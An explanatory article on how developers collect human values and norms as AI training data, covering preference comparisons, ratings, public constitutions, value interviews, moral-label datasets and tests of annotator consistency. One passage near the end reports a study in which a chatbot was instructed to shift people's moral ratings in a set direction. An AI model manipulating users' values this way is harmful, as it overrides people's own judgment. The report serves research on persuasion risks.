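# Collecting human values and norms as training data for AI

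## What is value data, and how is it collected?

Value data is any record of people's normative judgments (judgments about what is good, right or fitting) that developers gather to train or steer an AI model. The language model behind a chatbot first learns by predicting text from a huge, mixed collection that includes every side of most moral arguments. Developers then need evidence of which answers are better for post-training, the later phase that shapes how the model answers. Research groups have tried several ways of collecting this evidence from the public.

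To show how much the methods differ, the table gives what seven of them would record for one question. A parent tells a chatbot that a 10-year-old son refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer, and asks how to "make him behave properly". Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) put this question to members of the American public in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* Suppose the chatbot could give either of two replies. The rule reply proposes no screen time until the homework is done. The curiosity reply suggests finding out what interests the boy and tying the schoolwork to it. The interview entry in the table comes from the 2024 study, and the other entries are invented illustrations.

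| Method | What the person does | What the dataset keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Picks the better of two replies | Curiosity reply preferred to rule reply |
| Rating | Moves a slider for each reply | Curiosity reply 78, rule reply 55, out of 100 |
| Scenario label | Judges an act that a short text describes | "I smashed my son's computer because he skipped his homework": wrong |
| Principle with votes | Writes a rule for the chatbot, or votes on one | "The AI should back parents' house rules": 61 agree, 22 disagree, 17 pass |
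| Interview | Explains what matters in such a choice | "Igniting Curiosity", with a list of things to look for, such as signs of genuine interest |
| Survey score | Rates a general statement before seeing any reply | "It is important that an AI gives factual answers": 90 out of 100 |
| Behaviour trace | Talks to the chatbots as he or she likes | Six messages to the model that gave the curiosity reply, two to the other |

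Comparisons are easy to make, but they don't record how strongly a person prefers one reply to another. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) used ratings partly for that reason. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that participants would not anchor on their earlier scores. Engineers can turn ratings into a ranking, but they can't recover the ratings from a ranking. Ratings are noisier, however, because using a slider takes more thought than choosing between two replies, and two people may mean different things by a 70.

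PRISM participants also filled in a survey before they talked to any model. They scored the importance of attributes such as factuality and creativity, described their own values in a few sentences, and wrote a short instruction for how an AI should behave. Researchers can therefore compare each person's general statements with their judgments of particular replies.

Two years later, 530 of them returned for a second study, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which each person talked to four models side by side in four conversations. Participants picked the best opening reply, ranked and rated the finished conversations, and named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription. They also chose which model to address first and how many messages to send it, so the log also records their behaviour. Nobody had to pay the price they named, so it is a stated preference, like the ratings.

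### Values, norms, preferences and goals

These records capture different kinds of things. A value is something a person treats as worth upholding for its own sake when choosing, not only as a means. The idea goes back to the philosopher Charles Taylor. Klingefjord and colleagues illustrate it with someone choosing a restaurant where they can reconnect with a dear friend. The person looks for a place that is open and that allows for intimacy. Both criteria affect the choice, but only intimacy counts as a value, because it is the only one the person wants to honour.

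A norm is a shared expectation about how people should act in a kind of situation. A preference is a ranking of one option over another, and it may or may not rest on a value. A goal is an outcome someone is trying to bring about. In the homework case, the parent's goal is finished homework, and a common norm is that schoolwork comes before games. Someone who chooses the curiosity reply expresses a preference. They may want the child's interest to grow, they may respect his independence, or they may just like shorter replies. A comparison dataset records the same entry in each case.

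The main argument for collecting values directly, as Klingefjord and colleagues put it, is that preferences and goals can go out of date while the value behind them stands. Preferences depend on how a person currently understands the options, and goals are often strategies for serving some value. The argument's weak point is the line between ends and means, which they themselves call "a bit vague". In a story they generated about the homework question, the wish to instil discipline turns out to rest on a wish for achievement and personal growth. That makes discipline look like a means, although plenty of parents would say they value it in its own right.

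### From a judgment to a trained model

Developers who want to use records of people's values have to elicit them, put them into a common structure, reconcile those that conflict, and train a model on the result. These steps are easy to see with interviews. Someone has to turn a rambling conversation about homework into a short text, and someone has to decide what to do when one parent's text favours discipline and another's favours curiosity. Comparisons have a common structure from the start, and the training calculation reconciles conflicts between them without anyone having to do it by hand.

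That arithmetic usually runs through a reward model, a model that engineers train on human comparisons or ratings so that it can score another model's outputs. The standard formula dates from 1952, when the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it for ranking items from paired comparisons. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, name it as a basis of many methods of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of techniques that trains chatbots on people's judgments. It gives each reply a score, r, and turns two scores into the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B:

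$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If the curiosity reply scores 2 and the rule reply scores 1, the chance that a person prefers the curiosity reply is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. This chance depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result.

Training uses the formula to infer scores from people's choices. The reward model scores the two replies in each pair, the formula converts those scores into a probability for the choice the person made, and the training procedure adjusts the reward model to raise that probability. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores come to predict what people pick. The chatbot then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the chatbot towards replies that score well.

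If 60 out of 100 parents prefer the curiosity reply, the best-fitting gap between the two replies' scores is the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. The gap would be the same if all 100 parents were torn and each leaned slightly towards the curiosity reply, so nobody can tell from the scores whether parents disagree with each other or are individually unsure. A chatbot that simply maximises the score will favour the curiosity reply for everybody, including the 40 parents who wanted a rule.

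Engineers can also skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the pairs, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO keeps the same formula but replaces r with a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the reply's probability under the model in training to its probability under the original model. Kirk and colleagues used DPO to train a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the pooled PRISM preferences. They also trained a second version that learned a separate numerical profile for each participant, which is one way to avoid averaging away the 40 parents' preferences.

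A constitution is a written set of principles used to train a model. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a language model is given a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful" and picks the reply that fits it better. Engineers then train on these comparisons much as they would on human ones. The method needs far less human labour than RLHF, and anybody can read the principles, whereas the values behind a file of comparisons aren't written down. But a short principle can be interpreted in several ways. A reply to the homework question could be respectful to the parent or to the boy, and which of these counts depends on the model that compares the replies.

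### Two exercises with the public

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran Collective Constitutional AI to find out what an AI constitution drawn from the public would look like. Huang and colleagues report that 1,002 US adults took part, a sample matched to the population on age, gender, income and geography. A screening question removed people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without the question had produced poor data. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), a summary for policymakers, describes the sample as "roughly representative".

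Participants used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" on other people's statements. The organisers seeded it with 21 statements of their own because pilot participants had not known what to write. To limit repeats and nonsense, participants had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. The public submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

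Moderators then cut the pool to 275 statements by removing duplicates, abuse, nonsense and anything they considered irrelevant, and they rewrote some clumsy entries. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution cannot give a chatbot the means to report anything. Huang and colleagues selected from the remaining statements by group-aware consensus, a measure that favours statements with support in every cluster of opinion. They merged overlapping statements by hand and reworded the result into the "Choose the response that…" form. The researchers acknowledge that they made a fair number of decisions in turning the public's statements and votes into a constitution.

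The other project, Moral Graph Elicitation from the Meaning Alignment Institute, is the source of the homework question. Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 people who matched the US population on age, sex and political affiliation. Each person picked one of three contested prompts: the parent's request, a Christian girl asking what to do as she considers an abortion, or a user asking what weapons the January 6 rioters used. The median participant took 15 minutes.

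A chatbot running on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, interviewed the participants. It asked each person what a good reply should take into account, then what they pay attention to when making that sort of choice. If the person answered with a slogan, the chatbot asked what good thing the slogan was meant to protect. If that didn't help, it asked about an episode from the person's own life or someone they admire. It then wrote a values card, a short record of what the person pays attention to when choosing based on that value, which they could edit until it was accurate. Participants also read three short stories about someone moving from one value to another and judged whether that person had become wiser. Their votes link the cards into a network called the moral graph.

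Because a vote on Polis takes only one click, a thousand people could judge many statements, but their votes don't include their reasons. An interview collects those reasons but takes a quarter of an hour per person for a single question.

### Two datasets of moral labels

In an older approach, people judge described acts. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) introduced the ETHICS dataset, which has more than 130,000 examples and measures how well models predict common moral judgments. It covers justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the scenarios after passing a qualification test. For the short everyday cases, they wrote one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and one in which the narrator does not. Other workers then relabelled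 the scenarios, and the researchers discarded those with low agreement.

For longer cases, they used a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. They kept posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement. For the well-being section, workers ranked the two scenarios in each pair by pleasantness instead of labeling them, and the models trained on those pairs with the same mathematics that reward models use.

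All this filtering produces clean labels by removing examples on which people disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues intended this because they wanted to test knowledge of widely shared judgments, and they avoided topics such as capital punishment. The filter would remove a question like the parent's, on which reasonable people disagree.

The Commonsense Norm Bank is much larger. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues assembled about 1.7 million judgments to train Delphi, a model that answers moral questions about everyday situations (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). Most of the material came from existing datasets. Their later paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), traces roughly 1.5 million entries to Social Chemistry, a dataset of everyday situations, 144,000 to Moral Stories, 28,000 to Social Bias Frames and 21,000 to ETHICS. The researchers used templates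 to convert everything into questions and answers. Some answers are yes or no, and others are free-form phrases such as "it is rude".

The Norm Bank's judgments come mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. The judgments cover manners as well as morals, because Jiang and colleagues see no firm line between the two, so much of the bank records norms more than values. The bank has 1.7 million rows but fewer separate judgments, because its builders generated logically paired versions of the yes-or-no items, as *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) describes.

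Both datasets are still in use, though models can now predict much of what they contain. Alizadeh and colleagues had four open models label 2,024 Norm Bank items without human labels, by searching for mutually consistent answers. All four matched the crowdworkers' verdicts on at least 81% of items. Another human label adds little when a model can already guess what people will say, so contested questions like the parent's are more useful to ask.

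### Four ways the data can fail

A collected value may be too vague to use. One statement from the Polis exercise reads "The AI should always do the right thing". Anybody can agree with it, but it doesn't help anyone choose between the rule reply and the curiosity reply. A legible value is written so that its holder recognises it and others can tell which behaviour satisfies it.

Values may also conflict. The same exercise produced the statement "The AI should not give advice", but it also included a seed statement that the AI should be as helpful to the user as possible. The parent wants advice, so a chatbot cannot follow both. A collection is coherent when it has no unresolved contradictions. Huang and colleagues did not address this problem and left the trade-offs between principles to the model.

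Repeating an idea can give it extra weight that nobody chose. The word "harmless", for example, appears six times in the constitution Anthropic wrote for its own models. De-duplication means finding and merging entries that express the same value, which requires a test for when two values are the same.

Finally, the values people state may differ from their enacted values, the ones that guide their choices. In PRISM, the importance people gave an attribute in the survey correlated only weakly with the importance they gave it when explaining why they preferred a particular reply. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the conversations, the models or the task design may account for some of the gap.

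## Do people's answers record values they hold?

Training a model on people's judgments only makes sense if those people had a view and their answers recorded it. Survey researchers have had reason to doubt both for sixty years. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply those doubts to the data used to train chatbots. They argue that developers should check whether an answer reflects a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with other people's answers.

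Suppose a parent gives the curiosity reply 78 points out of 100 today and 41 in two weeks. She may have had no opinion on either day, misread the reply once, had a different child in mind, or changed her view. Most datasets would include only one of the two scores, and nobody could tell from that score which of these had happened.

### Answers with no settled view behind them

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. The political scientist Philip Converse introduced the idea in 1964, after comparing the same people's answers to the same policy questions at different times. For many people on many issues, the correlation between earlier and later answers was close to zero. People answer anyway because they want to be cooperative or don't want to look ignorant. When survey designers add a "don't know" option, the distribution of answers changes greatly,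 as Ghafouri and colleagues recount. Polis participants could pass on a statement, but someone who has to move a slider or pick one of two replies usually has no such option.

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, based on whatever the question draws attention to. The psychologist Paul Slovic described this in 1995, drawing on decades of experiments. People will choose option A over option B and then give B the higher score when they have to rate both, so asking for comparisons rather than ratings can change which option ranks higher. People also decide differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate, although the two are equivalent.

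The political scientist John Zaller proposed in 1992 that people hold many considerations and that their answers depend on which ones come to mind. If that is right, a preference constructed while answering can still rest on real values. A parent who cares about both discipline and curiosity might favour a reply that stresses rules after a bad school report and one that encourages curiosity after a good one, even though her values haven't changed.

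People may also understand the question differently. When annotators judge which reply is more "helpful", one may look for information, another for emotional support and another for steps to follow. Psychometricians call this measurement non-invariance: the same question measures different things in different people. Two parents who disagree about which reply is more helpful might share the same values and differ only in what they take "helpful" to mean. A clearer question would remove this misunderstanding, which a model with a separate profile for each parent would preserve.

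### Four tests of consistency

If someone holds a view, it should stay the same when things unrelated to it change. Ghafouri and colleagues list four tests based on this idea. The homework examples in the table are invented.

| Test | What the researcher changes | Example | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated item | Only the time | The parent rates the curiosity reply again two weeks later | A non-attitude |
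| Reworded item | The wording, with the meaning kept | "Is this helpful?" becomes "Does this assist the user effectively?" | A constructed preference |
| Changed order | The position of the replies | The rule reply comes first instead of second | Settling for the first acceptable reply, or anchoring on it |
| Several items on one value | The question, with the value kept | Five questions touch on a child's independence | No coherent position, or one that is still forming |

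For repeated items, a person's score is the share of items on which the two answers match:

$$\text{Temp}_a = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\mathbf{1}\big[\,|r_a(x,t_1)-r_a(x,t_2)| \le \tau\,\big]$$

Here X is the set of repeated items, r is the rating that person a gives item x at each of two times, and τ is the largest gap that still counts as a match. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest setting τ to 15 points on a 100-point scale. When people choose between two replies, only identical answers count as a match, so someone who tosses a coin will score about 0.5. The same calculation can be used to compare answers before and after a change in wording or order. When several items cover the same value, researchers look at how strongly the answers correlate.

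None of these tests can detect when annotators interpret a word differently from one another. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give the same answer next week and pass. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how alike two model answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again in reverse order, their rating never moved by more than one point. Yet different annotators' ratings of similarity in meaning had a correlation of only 0.445, so they may have had different ideas of what counts as similar.

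Researchers need other methods to detect when people interpret the same question differently. In differential item functioning analysis, they compare people from different groups who have similar overall scores on a trait, and look for individual questions that the groups answer differently. They can also ask people how they understood the question, which the interviews used to create values cards already partly do.

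### PRISM and PluriHarms under test

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, they found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 (20%), from 103 people. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), where 100 annotators in the United States rated how harmful prompts were, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent.

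Both rates probably overstate the instability. In 70 of PRISM's 136 inconsistent pairs, the prompts matched but the replies differed, and someone who gives different replies different scores is using the slider as intended. Only 44 of the inconsistent pairs had the same prompt, reply and model. PRISM doesn't report how many exact repeats received consistent scores, so the rate of inconsistency among exact repeats can't be calculated. The PluriHarms count covers seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the prompts differed in ways that should affect the rating, such as the age of a child at risk.

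The median PRISM annotator had an inconsistency rate of 56.4%, far above the 20% figure, mainly because the two figures come from different pools of pairs. The median fits the results of a much wider search, which found 43,933 similar pairs and classed 24,138 of them (55%) as inconsistent. A median can also exceed a pooled rate because pooling gives more weight to people who contribute many pairs.

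That wider pool is probably mostly pairs of replies to the same prompt. Up to four models answered each opening prompt in PRISM, and four replies make six pairs, so 8,011 conversations could produce about 48,000 pairs. If the pool is mostly such pairs, the 55% mostly reflects people liking some replies better than others.

The 44 exact repeats are better evidence. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello", an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44, including this one, as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference that would produce such scores. They attributed 14 to constructed preferences. One person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, and a reader could see that answer as either balanced or evasive.

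Four more cases looked like mistakes. In one, the model had only repeated the user's question, and the same person gave that reply scores of 47 and 1. In the last case, a participant gave scores of 63 and 85 to a reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person. The researchers thought this participant held a real view that had not yet settled.

These proportions can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are in PRISM, because the researchers selected all 44 cases for being inconsistent. They also classified the cases themselves, partly by type of content, so it isn't very surprising that all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were classed as non-attitudes. Only four cases involved ethical or political content, and none of those was classed as a non-attitude. The exercise therefore provides little evidence that people lack moral views,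 though it does give a good reason not to ask them to rate greetings.

Some of the repeats may have appeared at the same time. After the opening turn, PRISM participants rated two replies from the same model, and two short replies could easily be identical. A person who sees identical replies side by side may set the sliders differently just to continue the conversation.

PluriHarms can be used to test whether rewording a request changes people's ratings. The researchers judged three of its seven pairs to be the same request in different words. In 47 of the 281 annotator responses to those pairs (17%), the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, an annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms". The same person gave 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels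 while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

### Do inconsistent annotators change the labels?

To see whether this matters for training data, Ghafouri and colleagues measured how widely each PluriHarms annotator's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or child harm. They divided that variation by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio well below 1 means the person rates the prompts in a theme alike. The half of annotators with lower ratios rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between the ratio and a person's mean harm rating was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistent annotators tend to be more permissive, so their errors don't cancel out.

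The limits of the scale could produce much of this pattern. Someone who rates every prompt in a grim theme between 90 and 100 has little room to vary, while someone who rates them around 60 can vary widely in both directions. Dividing by the person's own overall variation only partly corrects for this, because that figure also includes their ratings of harmless prompts at the other end of the scale.

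The ratio also counts careful distinctions as inconsistency. A theme like child harm can contain both a worried parent's question and a request from an abuser. An annotator who scores them 20 and 95 will get a higher ratio than one who gives 95 to both.

The researchers then simulated small annotation projects by repeatedly drawing five annotators for each prompt and labelling it harmful or not by majority. They report that removing the inconsistent annotators flips the label for 18.6% of prompts. In their detailed results, however, 17 labels flipped when they used only the more consistent half of the annotators, and 11 flipped when they used only the less consistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, and 28 out of 150 is almost exactly 18.6%, so the reported figure seems to add the two results together. If so, removing inconsistent annotators would flip only about 11% of labels. The researchers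 also don't compare this with removing a random half of the annotators, which would change some close calls too.

### Does the noise average out?

Reward models are designed for noisy data. If enough people answer, a model can still learn which reply people with a view prefer, even when other annotators choose at random, but it will underestimate how strong that preference is. Suppose 80% of people with a view prefer the curiosity reply, but 30% of annotators have no view and choose at random. The observed share falls to 71% and, by the formula from the previous section, the gap between the two replies' scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.90.

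The result is different if the people without a view share a habit. Suppose they make up 30% of annotators and all pick the longer reply, while only 40% of the other annotators prefer it. The longer reply then wins with 58% of the choices, and adding annotators with the same habits would not correct the error. Ghafouri and colleagues answer the objection in a similar way, arguing that the distortions they describe are systematic because they follow wording and task design, though they think better noise models could represent such patterns.

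Their data contain an example of each kind. One pair of prompts asked how to find weaknesses in an app, with one mentioning a security researcher and the other a student of penetration testing. Although 22% of annotators changed their rating by more than 30 points between the two, the individual changes nearly cancelled out, and the average harm ratings were 48.2 and 49.3. For the reactor prompts, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, and adding more annotators would not have closed that gap.

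However, one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the reactor pair is debatable because ignoring alarms to increase reactivity rapidly sounds more like sabotage than maximising power output does. Some annotators may have been responding to a real difference between the two prompts.

Most framing experiments show each version to a different group of people, so researchers can compare only the groups' averages. An experiment like that would have found almost no effect from the wording of the app prompts. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that such designs can't accurately estimate how far framing affects people's moral judgments. They instead gave both versions to the same people, for four types of moral framing.

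Pooled answers can be very reproducible. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares ways of placing advertisements in chatbot replies, repeatedly split its human judgments into random halves and found reliabilities of 0.975 when the ads carried a label and 0.966 when they didn't. This is good evidence that random noise averages out, but it can't rule out a shared bias, because both halves would contain it. The study randomised the order of the replies, which removes one likely source of such bias.

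Inattention is another possible explanation for the inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that PluriHarms excluded annotators who failed attention checks, and that those who remained rated clear cases sensibly. Ratings of two harmless questions about where Goldman Sachs executives studied give a rough estimate of the remaining carelessness. Only 5% of annotators rated those two questions more than 30 points apart, compared with 22% for the app prompts and 24% for the reactor prompts. Ratings near zero have less room to vary, so the 5% may underestimate carelessness, but carelessness probably doesn't explain all of the difference. The case against inattention is weaker for PRISM, where the researchers attribute some of the repeats to careless reading.

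### Building the checks into a dataset

Repeated items are cheap. A project that pays 50 cents for each of 10,000 ratings would spend $250 more to repeat 5% of them. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend putting at least 20 other items before each repeat and giving every annotator at least 15 to 20 repeats. That is enough to find people who answer at random, but too few to rank everyone else precisely, because someone whose answers match 80% of the time in the long run will usually match on somewhere between 13 and 19 of 20 repeats. Rewording tests take more skill, because someone has to write pairs of questions that mean the same thing. A full check, with a retest after one or two weeks and interviews about how people understood the questions, roughly doubles the cost.

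Developers can then drop the answers that fail, give them less weight in training, or rewrite the question. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten participants to repeat their choices between AI answers after three days. Participants were inconsistent on choices they had originally marked as only "slightly better", so the paper tested its models only on choices marked "much better".

This filtering gives cleaner data, but it also removes the close calls. On moral questions, these may be the cases where people feel torn between two values, which developers would want to know about. In PluriHarms, keeping only the more consistent annotators would also make the harm ratings stricter, so what looks like quality control also affects whose judgments count. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether any such filtering produces a better reward model.

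Screening people in advance doesn't look promising either, because demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency in PluriHarms. Differences between themes accounted for more than four times as much variance as differences between annotators, so developers may learn more by looking for questions that produce inconsistent answers than for annotators who give them.

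### Asking moral questions again

Most PRISM repeats concerned greetings, facts and matters of taste, but psychologists have run the same test on moral questions. *How stable are moral judgments* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) summarises a study of sacrificial dilemmas, in which an action would harm some people to save others. Participants rated whether someone should act, then rated the same cases again six to eight days later. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. On average 49% of the ratings changed, but only 14% changed enough to revise the verdict, for example from judging that someone should act to no longer judging so. A dataset that records verdicts is therefore likely to be more stable than one that records exact ratings.

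*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compared judgments about these dilemmas with more ordinary moral opinions, using statements from two standard questionnaires about morality. All three kinds of judgment were about equally stable, even though the dilemmas are meant to be hard.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study with a direct link to AI training. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each patient had eight features, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, past violent crimes and drinking habits. The researchers analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 choices, and six of these came up twice in every session. An earlier study of the same question by Boerstler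 and colleagues had fewer than 50 participants.

People departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the scenario. Someone answering by coin toss would do so about 34% to 38% of the time with this number of repeats, so most answers clearly reflected something about the person. The researchers shuffled the features and swapped the patients' positions each time to stop people from remembering their answers, so some changes in their answers may come from the layout rather than the passage of time.

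People changed their answers more often when they found a choice difficult, weighed more features, or took longer to decide. We would expect this from people with steady values who are torn. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a person picks the higher-scoring of two patients 95% of the time when their scores differ by 3, but only 62% of the time when they differ by 0.5. A changed answer to a hard question is therefore weak evidence that someone has no view, since the options may just have been close.

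### When is a changed answer learning?

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session, to see whether the way people decided had changed. For 153 participants, both the repeated answers and the fitted models were relatively unstable. Models trained on these people's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than models trained on the choices of the 147 most stable participants. Some gap is almost inevitable, because inconsistent choices are hard to predict.

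For the unstable group, a model trained on one session usually predicted choices less accurately as the sessions went on. Random slips at a steady rate would have lowered accuracy by about the same amount in every session, so the decline means that either people's priorities changed or they slipped more often.

Another 49 people gave steady answers, but the models fitted to those answers shifted. Both they and the 147 stable participants relied on fewer features as the study went on. They may have grown tired and taken a shortcut, or they may have worked out, after dozens of choices, what mattered to them. Developers should prefer the early answers if people were tired and the late ones if they were learning. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which happened and that researchers need to collect people's reasons.

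Someone who changes their answer once and keeps the new one seems more likely to have learned something than someone who goes back and forth, but the effects of persuasion can last too. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral cases with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings. It argued for leniency with people who had judged an act harshly and for strictness with people who had judged it mildly. The new ratings would have looked stable on a retest, even though the direction of the chatbot's argument was set before participants gave any arguments of their own.

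People's reasons can reveal influences that their ratings don't show. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), some participants were told how controversial a case was or how certain a group felt about it. Among people in the control group who strengthened their judgment, 64% gave reasons of moral conviction and 4% gave reasons of conformity. Among those who strengthened their judgment after receiving the social information, 46% to 64% gave reasons of conformity, depending on the version. The ratings had all moved in the same direction, so only the explanations showed that many people were conforming.

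However, Rehren found that reasoned changes of mind could not easily explain the shifts in moral judgment. A developer could show people both of their answers and ask which one they stand by, and why. That would separate slips from changes that people endorse, although some people will make up a reason on the spot, just as they may have made up the original answer.

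## How is a value written down so that people and models can use it?

Suppose a parent gives the same answer to the homework question every time someone asks. A developer still has to write her view down clearly. A vague sentence may sound right to her because it is easy to agree with, yet leave others unsure which reply she would want.

### Principles that fit any reply

The Polis exercise produced several sentences like that. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists the 75 resulting principles. Four of them are instructions for a model to choose the response that "has the most good qualities", is "more convenient", is "most worthwhile" or is "most acceptable".

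These principles don't help a model choose between the two homework replies. The rule reply is more convenient for a parent who wants the homework done tonight, but the curiosity reply might spare her years of arguments, so either could be more worthwhile. A reader who disagrees with the model's choice can't point to any part of the principles that the model misapplied.

Other principles on the list are much clearer. One is to prefer the response that asks for clarification when the question is unclear, and another is to prefer the one that encourages the user to look at other sources. Two people who read the same pair of responses would usually agree on which one fits the principle. The 58 principles that Anthropic wrote itself also vary in clarity. One is to choose the most "helpful, honest, and harmless" response, while another rules out medical advice but allows general questions about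 biology and medicine.

Klingefjord and colleagues illustrated this criticism of the Polis exercise with six sample comments, including "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should be fun". They asked whether everyone who votes for such a comment holds the same value. Neither of those two comments reached the final constitution, and the organisers wrote another of the six as an example for participants. The criticism still applies to entries that the constitution did include, such as the one about good qualities.

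The selection method may have favoured vague statements. Huang and colleagues calculated group-aware consensus by multiplying together the estimated share of each opinion group that agrees with a statement:

$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g\in G}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

Here s is the statement and G is the set of opinion groups. Participants fell into two groups and the cut-off was 0.723, so a statement equally popular with both needed about 85% agreement in each. A statement with 95% support in one group and 60% in the other would score 0.57 and fail. A statement that takes a side will often lose the support of one group, while a vague statement can keep the support of both because readers can each interpret it in their own way. The organisers' examples included one statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare, but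 neither is among the 75 principles.

### One concern in seven formats

Researchers have tried to make entries more specific by adding structure. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collected short rules of thumb about everyday situations. *NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) presents norms with a setting and roles. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced ValuePrism, which links values, rights and duties to particular situations.

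The table shows how seven formats might handle one of ValuePrism's situations, telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings. The entries for the principle, the value tied to a situation and the values card come from the sources. The others are invented.

| Format | Entry | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Single word | Honesty | Whether a white lie counts as dishonest |
| Rule | Never lie to a friend | Whether keeping quiet is a lie |
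| Principle | "Choose the response that is as truthful as possible" | Whether tact can limit what one says |
| Rule of thumb | "It's wrong to lie to a friend", labelled as a rule most people share | When the rule gives way |
| Structured norm | Setting: dinner party. Role: guest. Behaviour: praising a bad meal. Label: expected | What the guest cares about |
| Value tied to a situation | Honesty opposes the lie, and the friend's well-being supports it | Which of the two matters more |
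| Values card | "Honest Exchange", with a list that includes precise phrasings and openings for the other person to speak | What to do if careful wording still hurts |

Forbes and colleagues gave crowdworkers one-sentence situations and asked them to write one to five rules for each, with every rule pairing a judgment with an action. The workers wrote 292,000 rules for 104,000 situations. The instructions explained that a rule against being selfish was general enough to apply elsewhere, but a rule against refusing to share macaroni cheese with a younger brother was too specific.

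Workers then labelled the rules on 12 attributes, such as how many people would agree, how much social pressure there is to comply and which person in the story should follow the rule. One situation can produce rules that support different judgments. For example, the rules for someone who punches a friend for stealing include one against injuring people and one against theft. However, *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) found that many situations from a Reddit forum about personal conflicts had only a few rules, mostly supporting one side.

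Ziems and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, giving annotators a setting and a behaviour and asking under what conditions people would find that behaviour expected, okay or unexpected. Drinking coffee in a café is normal for a customer but not for a barista on duty. The conditions have to stay together because their effects don't simply add up. A waiter may drink soda, and people may drink soda while they work, but a waiter shouldn't drink soda while serving.

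NormBank has 155,000 of these norms, with an average of 2.6 conditions each. The extra detail gives people more to disagree about, and a majority of outside raters judged only about half of the annotations fully correct. Some disagreements arose because annotators knew different things. One recorded that Cambodians honour their ancestors at Cambodian New Year, and another, who probably didn't know the custom, marked it as unexpected. The labels describe what people expect, so they can't show whether anyone thinks the behaviour is worth upholding.

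ValuePrism does name values, but GPT-4 wrote them. Sorensen and colleagues took 31,000 situations that people had typed into the public demo of Delphi, the model trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank. For these situations, GPT-4 generated 218,000 values, rights and duties, each with a short explanation and a label for whether it supports the action, opposes it or could do either. In a sample of a tenth of the data, all three annotators approved 91% of the entries. When asked for missing considerations, annotators suggested one 0.35% of the time.

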